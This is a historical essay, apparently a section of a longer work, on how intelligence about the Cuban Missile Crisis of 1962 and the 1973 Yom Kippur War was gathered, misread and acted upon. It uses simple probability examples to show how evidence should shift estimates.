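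The real SA-2s made reports of missiles harder to judge, because an untrained observer could easily mistake one kind of missile for another. In September, American agencies circulated 882 reports on events inside Cuba, many of them about defensive missiles. Analysts sent the suspicious ones to the National Photographic Interpretation Center, where specialists compared them with aerial photographs. Each time, the specialists either found a harmless explanation or had no photographs of the right place. No flights were covering western Cuba, so the lack of photographs from there was not evidence either way about whether missiles were present.

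The breakthrough came from two refugees. One had seen a convoy carrying long, canvas-covered objects in Havana on 12 September. When questioned, he said they resembled the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range ballistic missile with a range of 1,020 nautical miles. The other had seen a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September. Analysts received the second report on 27 September and tentatively concluded that both men had seen the same convoy. The sightings were apparently independent, so each made the other more credible. An agent in Cuba had separately reported very secret work in the mountains near San Cristóbal and supplied coordinates. Between 1 and 3 October, analysts drew up a request for photographs of the area.

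Kennedy did not hear of their suspicions for about another week. He had ordered that reports about offensive weapons be tightly restricted, because a leak could force him to act. Officials applied the limits so broadly that the reports never reached his daily intelligence summary.

Some CIA officers feared that the White House would dismiss a request from them as the work of an over-aggressive agency, so they showed the evidence to a Defense Intelligence Agency officer and let him press for the flight. McCone, back in Washington, attacked the restrictions directly. On 4 October he presented a map of the parts of Cuba that no aircraft had photographed for over a month.

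On 9 October, officials agreed to one flight over western Cuba. A CIA officer estimated a 1 in 6 chance of losing a U-2, though Holland thinks this estimate was for a longer flight. If each flight had independently carried that risk, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in four flights would have been 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. The officials' caution was therefore understandable, although the SA-2 sites were not yet working as a single system.

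Accounts differ on whether the ground reports or McCone's pressure mattered more. Lehman says San Cristóbal had first priority, while McCone later denied that the flight went there because anyone suspected missiles. Both probably contributed, since McCone helped reopen western Cuba to U-2s and planners used the reports to decide where to look.

### The flight of 14 October and Penkovsky's documents

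Bad weather delayed the flight until Sunday 14 October, when Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes. He flew at an angle to his planned track, but luckily the two paths crossed at San Cristóbal.

The film reached the interpretation centre the next morning. *Photo Interpreters Recall Cuban Missile Crisis* credits Vincent DiRenzo, who led the team there, with first concluding that the photographs showed MRBMs. The interpreters compared the long objects under canvas with what they knew of Soviet missiles and found them far longer than an SA-2, which was about 35 feet long. The CIA later calculated that an SS-4 packaged without its warhead was about 68 feet long. The surroundings also fitted an MRBM site. Analysts counted 29 tents and 75 vehicles at one of the two suspected sites, according to the memorandum reprinted in Alpha History's *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba*.

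Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who had reported that the missile gap was a hoax, had also given the CIA and the British many documents on Soviet weapons. The CIA historian Ben Fischer says in SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that the documents included an operating manual for the SS-4. Analysts labelled this material IRONBARK. The CIA's *Front Matter Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* confirms that many of the agency's evaluations during the crisis drew on it.

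Photographs could show a missile and its launcher, but the documents helped analysts work out how soon the missile could be launched. On the evening of 18 October, the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), which bears the IRONBARK label, reported 16 SS-4s and eight launchers at two sites in western Cuba. The analysts judged that crews could launch the missiles within 18 hours of a decision and reload each launcher within five hours.

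Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile specialist, warned against treating such times as precise. He told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that it was important to admit uncertainty, because crews might need more or less time to set up missiles in Cuba than in the Soviet Union. Penkovsky did not warn of the Cuban deployment, which only a few top Soviet officials knew about. His documents were useful only once photographs showed something to compare them with.

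### A week before Khrushchev knew

Kennedy saw the evidence on 16 October and announced it on television on 22 October. In those six days, he and a small group of advisers, later called the Executive Committee or ExComm, could debate their response without Khrushchev knowing that they had found the missiles. Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 18 October and did not mention the missiles.

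The time to deliberate appears to have changed Kennedy's mind. On the first day, he expected at least to bomb the missile sites. Over the next few days, his advisers considered the consequences of bombing. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, an attack would kill Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev might retaliate against Berlin. By 21 October Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. It would stop further deliveries and leave Khrushchev to decide whether to use force.

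Keeping the discovery secret mattered as much as having time to deliberate. If Khrushchev had known that the Americans had found the missiles, he could have announced them himself, threatened retaliation in advance or sped up work on the sites. Kennedy would then have had to respond to a public challenge while Congress and the press demanded action.

The photographs also helped Kennedy persuade others. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, showed them to the Security Council on 25 October, with help from two officers McCone had sent to New York. After the Bay of Pigs, allied governments had good reason to doubt American claims about Cuba, but they could judge photographs for themselves more easily than a refugee's account.

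### If discovery had come later, or not at all

To credit the photographs with averting a war, it helps to ask what would probably have happened without them.

Holland argues that even a further delay of a week to ten days in finding the missiles could have been dangerous, because American officials would have discovered them and judged some of them operational at the same time. Kennedy would also have had less time before the elections of 6 November, and might have found it harder to hold back.

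The record gives this argument only limited support. By 18 October, while Kennedy's advisers were still debating, analysts considered the first missiles operational, and Kennedy chose the blockade anyway. By 27 October, analysts believed that all 24 MRBM launchers in Cuba were fully operational, and he still did not attack. Operational missiles might even have made an attack less likely. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued on 16 October that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready, because a surviving crew might fire at an American city. A later discovery might therefore have led to a settlement on worse terms rather than to war. Holland himself suggests an open exchange of the missiles in Cuba for the American Jupiters in Turkey. But this reasoning assumes that Kennedy would have stayed calm in a much more frightening first week.

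Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles himself in November, after the American elections. A CIA reconstruction (1964) concludes that, until at least September, he thought the United States would very probably acquiesce. According to Coffey, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, he expected Kennedy to live with the missiles once they were operational, as he himself had lived with American missiles in Turkey. If he was right, the American photographs of the missiles led to a blockade and a crisis that would not otherwise have taken place.

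Khrushchev was probably wrong about this. Kennedy had warned publicly in September that the United States would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. If he had accepted them two months later, he would have badly damaged his credibility just as Khrushchev was expected to return to the question of Berlin. To refuse, he would have had to confront a complete force with some 40 launchers. The missiles would also have remained dangerous in a later crisis, because American radar for detecting ballistic missiles did not cover an attack from Cuba.

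The photographs probably reduced the risk of war by letting Kennedy choose a limited response and by exposing the plan while Khrushchev could still abandon it. But they also led immediately to a confrontation between armed forces that knew much less about each other than their leaders thought.

### What the photographs did not show

American analysts never found a nuclear warhead in Cuba. On 18 October they reported no positive evidence of any, but advised officials to assume that warheads for the MRBMs could be there. The advice was sound, because the ship *Indigirka* had delivered warheads on 4 October, ten days before Heyser's flight. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis: A Nuclear Order of Battle* (2012), Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen count 158 warheads that reached Cuba, some of which were never unloaded. Sixty were for the medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The other 98 were for tactical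 weapons, meant for use against an invading army or fleet: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft.

Analysts had seen some of the tactical launchers. A low-flying aircraft photographed a Luna on 25 October, but the rocket could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and officials did not know that nuclear warheads had arrived in Cuba.

They also badly underestimated the number of Soviet soldiers. At the end of August, the CIA calculated that the newly found SA-2 sites would need 1,500 to 2,000 men. In mid-September it estimated that about 4,200 Soviet technicians would soon be on the island, and by 22 October the American figure was 8,000 to 10,000. Coffey gives the true number as 41,000. Many had come in the holds of cargo ships, so counting passenger ships did not help much. Estimates based on visible equipment also left out units that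 nobody had seen.

| | American picture in late October | What was there |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops | 8,000–10,000 | About 41,000 |
| MRBMs | 33 seen | 42, by the Soviet count |
| Warheads for the MRBMs | None found, but assumed available | 36 |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | None found | 98 |
| Nuclear torpedoes on submarines near Cuba | Not known | One on each of four submarines |

American commanders were planning an invasion based on the middle column. About a week of air strikes would have preceded landings by well over 100,000 soldiers and marines. Planners expected about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, assuming no nuclear weapons were used. The invaders would have met a Soviet force at least four times the expected size, with nuclear warheads that could have destroyed a beachhead or the base at Guantánamo.

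Whether Soviet officers would have used them is uncertain. Gribkov revealed at a 1992 conference in Havana that General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, initially had oral authority to use the Lunas against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. But Moscow never signed the written version of that order, and on 27 October it explicitly forbade him to use nuclear weapons without its approval. The warheads had no electronic locks, so the ban depended on officers obeying it under bombardment. After learning of the weapons, McNamara said the United States would almost certainly have answered a nuclear attack on its troops with nuclear weapons.

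The secrecy was also a Soviet mistake. If Khrushchev wanted the tactical weapons to deter an invasion, he needed Kennedy to know about them. In the bargaining example, the defender makes a risky offer because it underestimates the challenger. Here the Soviet Union was the challenger, and by hiding the weapons it helped the United States underestimate it.

### The torpedo aboard B-59

The US Navy knew that Soviet submarines were approaching Cuba and set out to force them to the surface, but it did not know that each of the four carried a nuclear torpedo. On 24 October, the American government sent Moscow a description of the signals its ships would use, which included dropping small practice charges. Soviet submarine commanders later said they never received it.

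On 27 October, American destroyers found the submarine B-59 and dropped practice charges around it. The crew had endured days of extreme heat and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm the captain, and the submarine surfaced.

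In *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005), Svetlana Savranskaya notes that other submariners dispute parts of this story. In a separate account, Arkhipov places the most dangerous moment just after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired warning shots. It is therefore unclear how close Savitsky came to firing.

Both versions are worrying because the Americans thought they were sending a harmless signal that the crew would understand, while the crew could reasonably have taken the explosions for an attack. Better submarine tracking increased this danger because it let the navy find and harass a vessel without knowing about its most important weapon.

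### Two U-2s on 27 October

That same Saturday, Soviet air defences fired SA-2 missiles at a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission because they expected an American attack and feared that the aircraft had photographed their positions. American officials had earlier agreed to bomb an SA-2 site if a U-2 was shot down, and many of them assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate. Soviet commanders had kept the integrated air defence system switched off until late October, so the same flight two weeks earlier would have been much less dangerous.

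Kennedy chose not to retaliate immediately. His restraint mattered because American officials had mistaken a local decision for Soviet policy, and bombing the site would have killed Soviet soldiers over an order Khrushchev had not given.

Captain Charles Maultsby had flown the other U-2 from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole and detect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he flew into Soviet airspace over the far north-east. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him. He eventually glided back to Alaska with almost no fuel.

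Much the same accident had happened over Sakhalin in August. That incident had helped persuade officials to restrict flights over Cuba, but the sampling flights continued even as both countries prepared for war. The day after the second accident, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber. American officials knew the flight was routine, but a Soviet officer watching it on radar had good reason to suspect a final reconnaissance before an attack.

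Kennedy could hardly have stopped the flights over Cuba. Low-level photographs taken on 27 October showed him which missiles were ready, and later flights let him check whether Khrushchev was keeping his promise to remove them. But the sampling flight could have waited, because it provided no information he needed that weekend.

### The Jupiters and the count of departing missiles

On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He said that if the Soviet Union removed its missiles and let the removal be verified, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. He added that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within a few months, but that the Soviet government must never present this as part of a deal. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles. He used the radio because diplomatic messages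 took hours, and that delay led the two governments to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963.

The promise about the Jupiters may not have been decisive. Fursenko and Naftali report that Khrushchev was already urging his colleagues to accept the public terms when Dobrynin's account of the meeting arrived. The promise still gave him something in return for retreating, though he could not boast of it. Holland calls it the most sensitive of the administration's secrets about the crisis. Kennedy did not tell even McCone, and the public had no firm confirmation for nearly three decades.

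The bargain also weakens Kent's claim that his analysts had read Washington correctly. Coffey points out that the analysts expected Kennedy to refuse any compromise and did not know that he had made one. Khrushchev wrongly believed that Kennedy would accept the missiles, but Kennedy was more willing to trade than his public position or his intelligence analysts suggested.

Castro had no part in the agreement and refused to let inspectors into Cuba, so the United States had to check the withdrawal from the air and at sea. The evidence was confusing at first. On 30 October, McCone told the Executive Committee that many of the devices used to raise the missiles had disappeared from view, but that he saw no sign of dismantling. The next day, he reported continued construction and concealment, though the movement of some launchers might be a first step towards removal. By 2 November, photographs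 showed that Soviet crews were dismantling the missile sites. Soviet sailors later pulled back the covers on their deck cargo so that American aircraft and ships could count the missiles.

The Soviet government said it had delivered 42 missiles and removed them all. American analysts had identified only 33, so they could not confirm the total from photographs of Cuba alone, and they examined Soviet shipping as well. Only seven Soviet freighters had hatches large enough for the missiles, and these had made 13 voyages to Cuba. Six of the voyages had almost certainly carried missiles, probably six or seven each, which gave a minimum of about 36. One or more of the other seven voyages might also have carried some. On 29 November, the CIA concluded that the Soviet claim was consistent with this evidence and that any hidden missiles were probably few.

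The analysts added that hiding missiles would be extremely risky for Moscow, because another discovery would probably end Castro's government. The same kind of argument had misled them in September. Relying on it was safer this time because the number of suitable ships and voyages put a rough upper limit on how many missiles could be hidden, whatever Khrushchev intended.

Khrushchev also agreed on 20 November to remove 42 bombers, and Kennedy ended the blockade. The analysts still could not explain one Soviet installation, at Mayarí Arriba, near Guantánamo. They thought it might be connected with missiles but had found no equipment for long-range missiles there. Michael Dobbs, in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), identifies it as a base for the nuclear-armed cruise missiles. A Soviet ship took the tactical warheads home on 1 December, and American officials did not learn until about thirty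 years later that the warheads had been in Cuba.

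## The Yom Kippur War, 1973: good sources and a wrong model

Israel had much better sources in 1973 than the United States had in 1962, when no American source knew what Khrushchev had decided about Cuba. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had recruited Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of the late Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an adviser to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Israel also had aerial photographs of the Egyptian front, listening devices on Egyptian telephone lines, and a personal warning from the king of Jordan. Even so, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year.

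Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in the Six-Day War of 1967, and both countries wanted their land back. The Suez Canal now separated the Israeli and Egyptian armies. Israel could not afford a large standing army, so it relied on reservists, who needed time to leave their jobs and reach the front. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, had assured the army that he would give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, found no grounds for such an absolute promise.

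### The conception

Israelis came to call the ruling assumption of Military Intelligence "the conception". The commission defined it as the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and in particular to paralyse the Israeli air force by hitting its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), a summary of research by the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, lists the weapons Egypt was supposedly waiting for: long-range aircraft to destroy the Israeli air force, and Soviet Scud ballistic missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt.

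This belief was well informed. Marwan had taken it directly from Egyptian discussions and documents, according to *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* by the Israeli columnist Amir Oren (2023). Sadat did want these weapons before going to war, and the Soviet Union was in no hurry to supply them. Israeli analysts did not expect the aircraft before 1974 or 1975.

The analysts had done part of what Jervis recommends, since they knew in advance what evidence would count against their view. If the aircraft and missiles arrived, war would become likely. But watching for deliveries could only show whether Egypt had met Sadat's condition for war, not whether he still intended to wait until it was met.

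Israeli analysts found even the deliveries hard to judge. Oren writes that Scuds had been in Egypt since early summer 1973, but that the analysts argued over whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them, and finally decided that the Egyptian army probably could not use them yet. Marwan also told the Mossad on the eve of war that Egypt's new missiles were not operational.

The belief that Syria would attack only together with Egypt made the error worse. It implied that a Syrian attack could be no more likely than an Egyptian one. An analyst who felt sure Egypt would not attack therefore had to find a harmless explanation for a Syrian build-up, however alarming it looked.

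### Sadat's smaller war

In late 1972 Sadat decided to fight with the weapons he had. His army would cross the canal, take a strip of land and hold it under the protection of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles. He did not need to bomb Israeli airfields, because he did not plan to retake all of Sinai by force. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains that he expected to need the strip for only a few days, until the superpowers forced both sides to negotiate.

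The Israelis assumed that for Egypt, too, winning meant recovering the lost territory by force. They were probably right that Egypt could not win such a war, but Israeli analysts did not ask whether Sadat might consider a limited and costly crossing a success. This is an example of mirror-imaging, which Brookings lists among the causes of the failure.

Israel had heard that Egypt might be planning something of this kind. In November 1972 Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for a larger operation. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes Israeli leaders' discussions of these reports. Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, expected "a small war", although he too thought it would consist of local incidents. David Elazar, the chief of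 staff, saw that Sadat might fight to break the stalemate over Sinai. Golda Meir, the prime minister, said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

Then Sadat postponed his plan and the canal stayed quiet, as it had at the end of 1971. The quiet seemed to vindicate Zeira, but it was poor evidence for the conception, because Sadat would have let many months pass without attacking whether he was waiting for bombers or preparing a smaller war.

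The way Israeli intelligence was organised also made the model harder to revise. Only Military Intelligence produced national assessments, and the Mossad had no formal role in them. Within the army, dissent could be unwelcome. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning just before the war that Syria would attack.

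### Talks that Sadat had given up on

During 1973 Sadat also tried to recover Sinai by negotiation. His national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, secretly met his American counterpart, Henry Kissinger, in February and May, and Sadat sent messages to Israel through visitors. Oren reports that when Meir met President Nixon and Kissinger on 1 March, she was willing to pull back only a few dozen kilometres from the canal. Sadat cared less about the size of the first pullback than about a guarantee of full withdrawal later. Meir's Labor Party, meanwhile, adopted a platform of keeping the eastern third of Sinai permanently.

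The historian Yigal Kipnis argues that Israeli leaders misread these contacts. In an interview for Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, he says that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan believed until the last minute that Sadat would give secret diplomacy another chance before going to war. Kipnis thinks this belief influenced the government's decisions much more than Zeira's estimates did.

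The Mossad's questions to Marwan on the eve of war give Kipnis some support. According to the telegram translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, the Israelis suggested to Marwan that a war would harm Egypt's recent political achievements and its chances of an understanding with Kissinger. He replied that nobody in Egypt hoped to gain anything from political contacts. The Israelis thought Sadat's interest in talks gave him a reason not to fight, but Sadat saw fighting as a way to get serious talks.

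Israel was like the defender in the bargaining example, who makes a low offer because it thinks the challenger is probably weak. Sadat could not correct this belief by threatening war, because he had threatened it so often without acting. Israel returned all of Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty, which suggests that a bargain was possible, though perhaps not in early 1973. The war changed what both sides were willing to accept. Before the war, Israel would have had to give up a strong defensive position for promises it had little reason to trust.

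### The alert of May 1973

In spring 1973 Israel again received warnings of war, and this time its army made costly preparations. Zeira still thought an attack unlikely. In May the Egyptian army held an exercise called Tahrir 23, and Israeli eavesdropping indicated that it was only a drill. No attack followed.

The episode strengthened confidence in the wrong things. Zeira had been right that war was not coming when more cautious people prepared for it, so his judgement carried more weight in October. Israel Hayom reports that senior defence officials also concluded that they could rely on their secret listening devices for at least 48 hours' notice.

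It also made another false alarm look damaging. A footnote by Kalman and Di-Nur cites Bar-Joseph's argument that Dayan feared the political damage if the government mobilized the nation during Yom Kippur and no attack came. A general election was due at the end of October.

It is hard to say what the Israelis should have learned from May. The eavesdropping evidence suggests that they correctly recognised a drill, but their preparations might also have discouraged Sadat from turning it into an attack. As Betts points out, a correct warning can look false if it deters the attacker.

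Egypt then used another exercise, Tahrir 41, to hide its preparations for the real attack. This works because many signs of an attack are also signs of an exercise. Suppose 1 exercise in 50 conceals an attack. Troops and bridging equipment move towards the canal either way, so seeing them leaves the chance of an attack at 2%. An analyst needs a sign that is common before an attack but rare during a drill. If an ally evacuates its civilians before half of all attacks and during only 1% of exercises, an evacuation raises the chance to about 50%:

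0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.51

These numbers are invented, but Israeli intelligence did receive a sign of this sort on the night of 4 October.

### The last two weeks

*A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) recounts that King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Meir on 25 September and warned her that the Syrian army was in "pre-jump positions". His information came from a senior Syrian commander who knew about deployments and contingency plans but not the timing. According to Marwan, Sadat chose the date of the attack, 6 October, on 25 September. Sadat told nobody until 2 October, when he informed his war minister. Even a perfectly placed spy could therefore have given the date only about four days in advance.

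The physical evidence was available sooner. The Agranat Commission describes the deployment along the fronts as unprecedented in size and in how the forces faced Israel. Military Intelligence explained the Syrian forces as defensive and the Egyptian ones as part of the exercise. Each explanation was plausible by itself, but both could be true only if the two armies had separate innocent reasons for massing at the same time.

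The Soviet Union began evacuating its advisers' families from Egypt and Syria on the night of 4 October. According to General Staff minutes quoted by Israel National News, Zeira reported that 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries and that he did not know why. He found the evacuation "most problematic and serious", according to Israel Hayom, but still did not expect Egypt and Syria to attack. The Soviets had better information. Marwan later said that Sadat had told the Soviet ambassador that he intended to fight, but not when.

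The commission wrote to Zeira that he had not fully disclosed what he knew about the families' departure, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. His branch's confidence began to weaken on 5 October, but its summaries still described the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low".

That Friday, Israel's leaders put the regular army on high alert and asked Washington to help calm the situation, but they did not call up the reserves.

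### The listening devices

One reason for their calm was a secret system that Israelis called the "special means of collection". The journalist Howard Blum describes it as a set of battery-operated devices attached to telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. The devices could pick up both calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. When Meir visited an intelligence base in Sinai in 1972, the unit's commander promised her a timely warning.

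The devices' batteries did not last long, and soldiers would have had to enter Egypt to replace them. In summer 1973 the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment, and from then on Israel switched the devices on only occasionally. Only Zeira had the authority to activate them. According to Bar-Joseph, three of Zeira's senior subordinates asked him to do so in the week before the war, but he refused because he feared losing the devices and did not expect an attack.

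On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," he answered. Elazar later said that he had twice asked whether all sources were in use and that Zeira had told him they were.

If the devices were off, this silence was no more informative than the lack of photographs from western Cuba in September 1962. Suppose Dayan had put the chance of war at 20% and believed that working devices would detect preparations four times out of five. Hearing that the lines were quiet should have lowered his estimate to about 5%. If he had known the devices were off, it should have stayed at 20%. Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) argues that confusion about whether the devices were on is the missing part of the explanation for why Israel mobilised late despite having so much information.

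How long the devices were on is disputed. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated them, says Zeira allowed only a technical check on the night of 4 October, which ended hours before Dayan asked his question. Zeira says he has a document proving that the devices worked for more than nine hours, until 11 on Friday morning, and picked up nothing of value. Kipnis has seen a telegram from the operator that he thinks supports Zeira. But even if Zeira is right, Elazar was mistaken in believing that the devices had been on all week.

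The devices might not have given a warning anyway. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew that Israel was listening and distributed the final order to attack by hand, in paper envelopes. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, doubts that the devices would have added anything, and says that Zeira had enough intelligence without them. This weakens the claim that switching them on would have saved Israel from surprise, but not the claim that false confidence in them did harm, since a leader who thinks a silent source guarantees peace may ignore ordinary photographs of an army preparing to cross a canal.

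The historian Adam Raz goes much further in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, arguing that Dayan knew the devices were off and was content for Egypt and Syria to attack first. On this view, Dayan wanted Israel to stop the attack at a new defensive line, which would break the political deadlock, and he did not need to know exactly when the attack would come. Raz argues that Elazar and Meir did not share this aim, so Zeira kept them uninformed.

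This would explain why Zeira misled his superiors, which Bar-Joseph thinks historians may never fully explain. But it works only if Dayan was pretending when he asked his question on 5 October. Dayan also had a simpler reason not to worry about the precise hour, since he believed the regular army could hold the line for the first few days.

### Marwan's warning in London

On the night of 5 October, Zamir met Marwan in London. At 03:50 the next morning, Meir's military secretary woke her with the news that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Marwan put the chance at "99 percent" rather than 100 because Sadat could still change his mind with his "finger on the button".

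He described simultaneous attacks in Sinai and the Golan. The Egyptians would build five or six bridges over the canal, using three for the main crossing and the others as diversions. They would try to take a strip about 10 kilometres deep and then decide what to do next. He also confirmed that the war was growing out of a large exercise, as he had once predicted.

However, he wrongly said that the attack would begin towards evening, and Israeli commanders prepared for 18:00. It began at about 14:00. The commission found that the four lost hours further disrupted the call-up and left the armoured forces near the canal badly positioned.

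In a book published in 1993, Zeira claimed that Marwan was a double agent who had deceived the Mossad for Egypt. The main arguments for this theory are that Marwan's warning came late and gave the wrong hour for the attack. The theory could also explain why his earlier reports had helped to establish the conception. Most Israeli intelligence officers reject it, according to Wilson Quarterly, and Bar-Joseph points to the ample warnings Israel's leaders received from the Mossad and other sources.

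The telegram from London makes the theory hard to believe. An agent deceiving Israel for Egypt would have had little reason to reveal the date, the limited aim and the fake bridges while Israel still had time to mobilise. Marwan even suggested that Israel might prevent the war by broadcasting the plan, to show Egyptian commanders that they had lost surprise. He may not have known the right hour. He said he had gone to Libya on 3 October, the day the Egyptian war minister flew to Damascus to continue the arrangements with Syria. His earlier reports could also have been accurate when he made them, because Sadat later changed his strategy.

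Marwan's report shows how poorly each side understood what the other knew. The Egyptians were surprised that Israel had not reacted to their preparations. They thought the Israelis were either confident and ready to destroy the Egyptian army, or did not understand what was happening. Marwan himself suspected that Israel knew everything and was pretending not to, but Israel really had not understood.

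His warning changed more minds than all the photographs had, but it did not convince everyone in Military Intelligence. About 90 minutes before the war, the branch circulated a brief that acknowledged signs of a coming attack. The branch still doubted that Egypt and Syria had decided on war, reasoning that both knew there was "no chance of succeeding", according to Israel Hayom's *Declassified Yom Kippur War archives highlight painful intel lapses* (2023).

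### The decision not to strike first

At 08:05 on 6 October, Meir met her senior ministers and commanders in Tel Aviv. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes two arguments between Elazar and Dayan. Elazar wanted to call up a large part of the reserves, and Dayan only some of them. Elazar also wanted to attack first, to destroy the Syrian air force and hit the anti-aircraft missiles, but Dayan was against it. Ynetnews' *Morning of Yom Kippur War* reports that Elazar said attacking first would give Israel a "huge advantage and save many lives".

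Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves and with Dayan on the first strike. She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days, and Kissinger had advised two Israeli ambassadors that Israel must never appear to have started a war. At 10:15 she promised the American ambassador that Israel would not attack first. Kissinger, now secretary of state, passed the promise on to the Soviets and the Egyptians, and told an Israeli diplomat that passing it on had committed the United States to Israel's restraint. At a noon cabinet meeting, which was still under way when the sirens sounded, Meir admitted that she had been "very drawn" to a first strike.

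In November she defended the decision by saying that Israel might have received nothing from the United States if it had struck first. The Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* records her adding that Israel had never managed to explain its first strike of 1967. In 1973 she had very good private evidence that an attack was coming, but much of it came from a spy she could not name. If Israel had bombed Syrian airfields, nobody else could have checked whether Syria would really have attacked.

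Elazar continued to believe that a first strike would have changed the course of the war. It might well have reduced Israeli losses in the Golan, though Egypt's dense missile defences would have remained. Meir gave up some military advantage, but her choice also made it harder for Egypt to persuade others that Israel was the aggressor. Egypt did claim that Israel had begun the fighting with a naval attack.

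### What an earlier warning might have done

An earlier Israeli mobilisation might have at least delayed the attack. Sadat depended on surprise to get his army across the canal, and Oren thinks that if Israel had mobilised, Sadat could have called off the attack, mocked the Israelis for panicking and waited for a better moment. He had already backed away from opening fire once, in December 1972. Marwan's suggestion that Israel publish the plan also depends on the idea that Sadat might call off the attack if he lost surprise.

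Israel told Egypt, through Kissinger, that it knew about the plan, but this failed to stop the attack. It was a poor test of whether disclosure could deter Egypt, because the message arrived only hours before the war, when Israel had barely begun to mobilise. With several days' warning, Israel could have put reservists on the canal, which would have been a much more convincing sign of readiness. But Sadat would still have wanted Sinai back, so deterrence would probably only have delayed a war.

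The clearest benefit of an earlier warning would have been smaller Israeli losses. Oren writes that Israel had one division in Sinai against five invading divisions, and that reserves had to travel 250 kilometres to reach the canal. About 2,656 Israeli soldiers died in the war, according to the Israel State Archives. More troops in place at the start would probably have saved many of them.

But warning alone would not have fixed everything. The Agranat Commission found that the army had no detailed plan for holding off an all-out attack on both fronts using only its regular forces, because it had relied entirely on the promised warning. Even on Saturday morning, commanders near the canal received no clear instructions.

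A warning could also have brought war sooner. In December 1972, Elazar told his colleagues that if Egypt and Syria were about to attack together, Israel would have to act against Syria "before it begins". Israel had already struck first in 1967. A few days before that war, as Brookings recounts, Israeli intelligence abandoned its belief that Egypt did not want to fight. Israel then used information about the Egyptian air force's deployment to justify the strike.

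Israel would have been less likely to respond to an earlier warning in 1973 with a first strike. Meir refused to strike first when she was nearly certain of an attack within hours, and a week earlier she would have had an even weaker case to present to Washington. She would also have had less need to strike with the reserves already at the front. An earlier warning would most likely have reduced the losses in the war or postponed it. After 1973, Israel and Egypt tried to make such warnings more dependable by accepting early-warning stations in Sinai.

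Once the war had begun, good intelligence helped to prolong it. Around 12 October, Israel was considering an early ceasefire after heavy losses. Bar-Joseph and Yossef find in *The Hidden Factors that Turned the Tide* that Israel then learned Sadat was about to renew his offensive, against his generals' advice. This knowledge helped Israel militarily, but it also kept Israeli leaders from accepting a ceasefire they did not want.

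### Blame for the surprise

The Agranat Commission published its first report on 1 April 1974, after hearing 58 witnesses. It blamed the surprise mainly on stubborn adherence to the conception, on Zeira's promise of certain warning and on his analysts' failure to interpret the reports they received. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research, Aryeh Shalev. It held that Dayan had acted reasonably in following his advisers, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the attack.

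Elazar objected that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different standards. He had a point, since both men had relied on the same estimates. The public was also angry at the political leaders, and Meir resigned within ten days.

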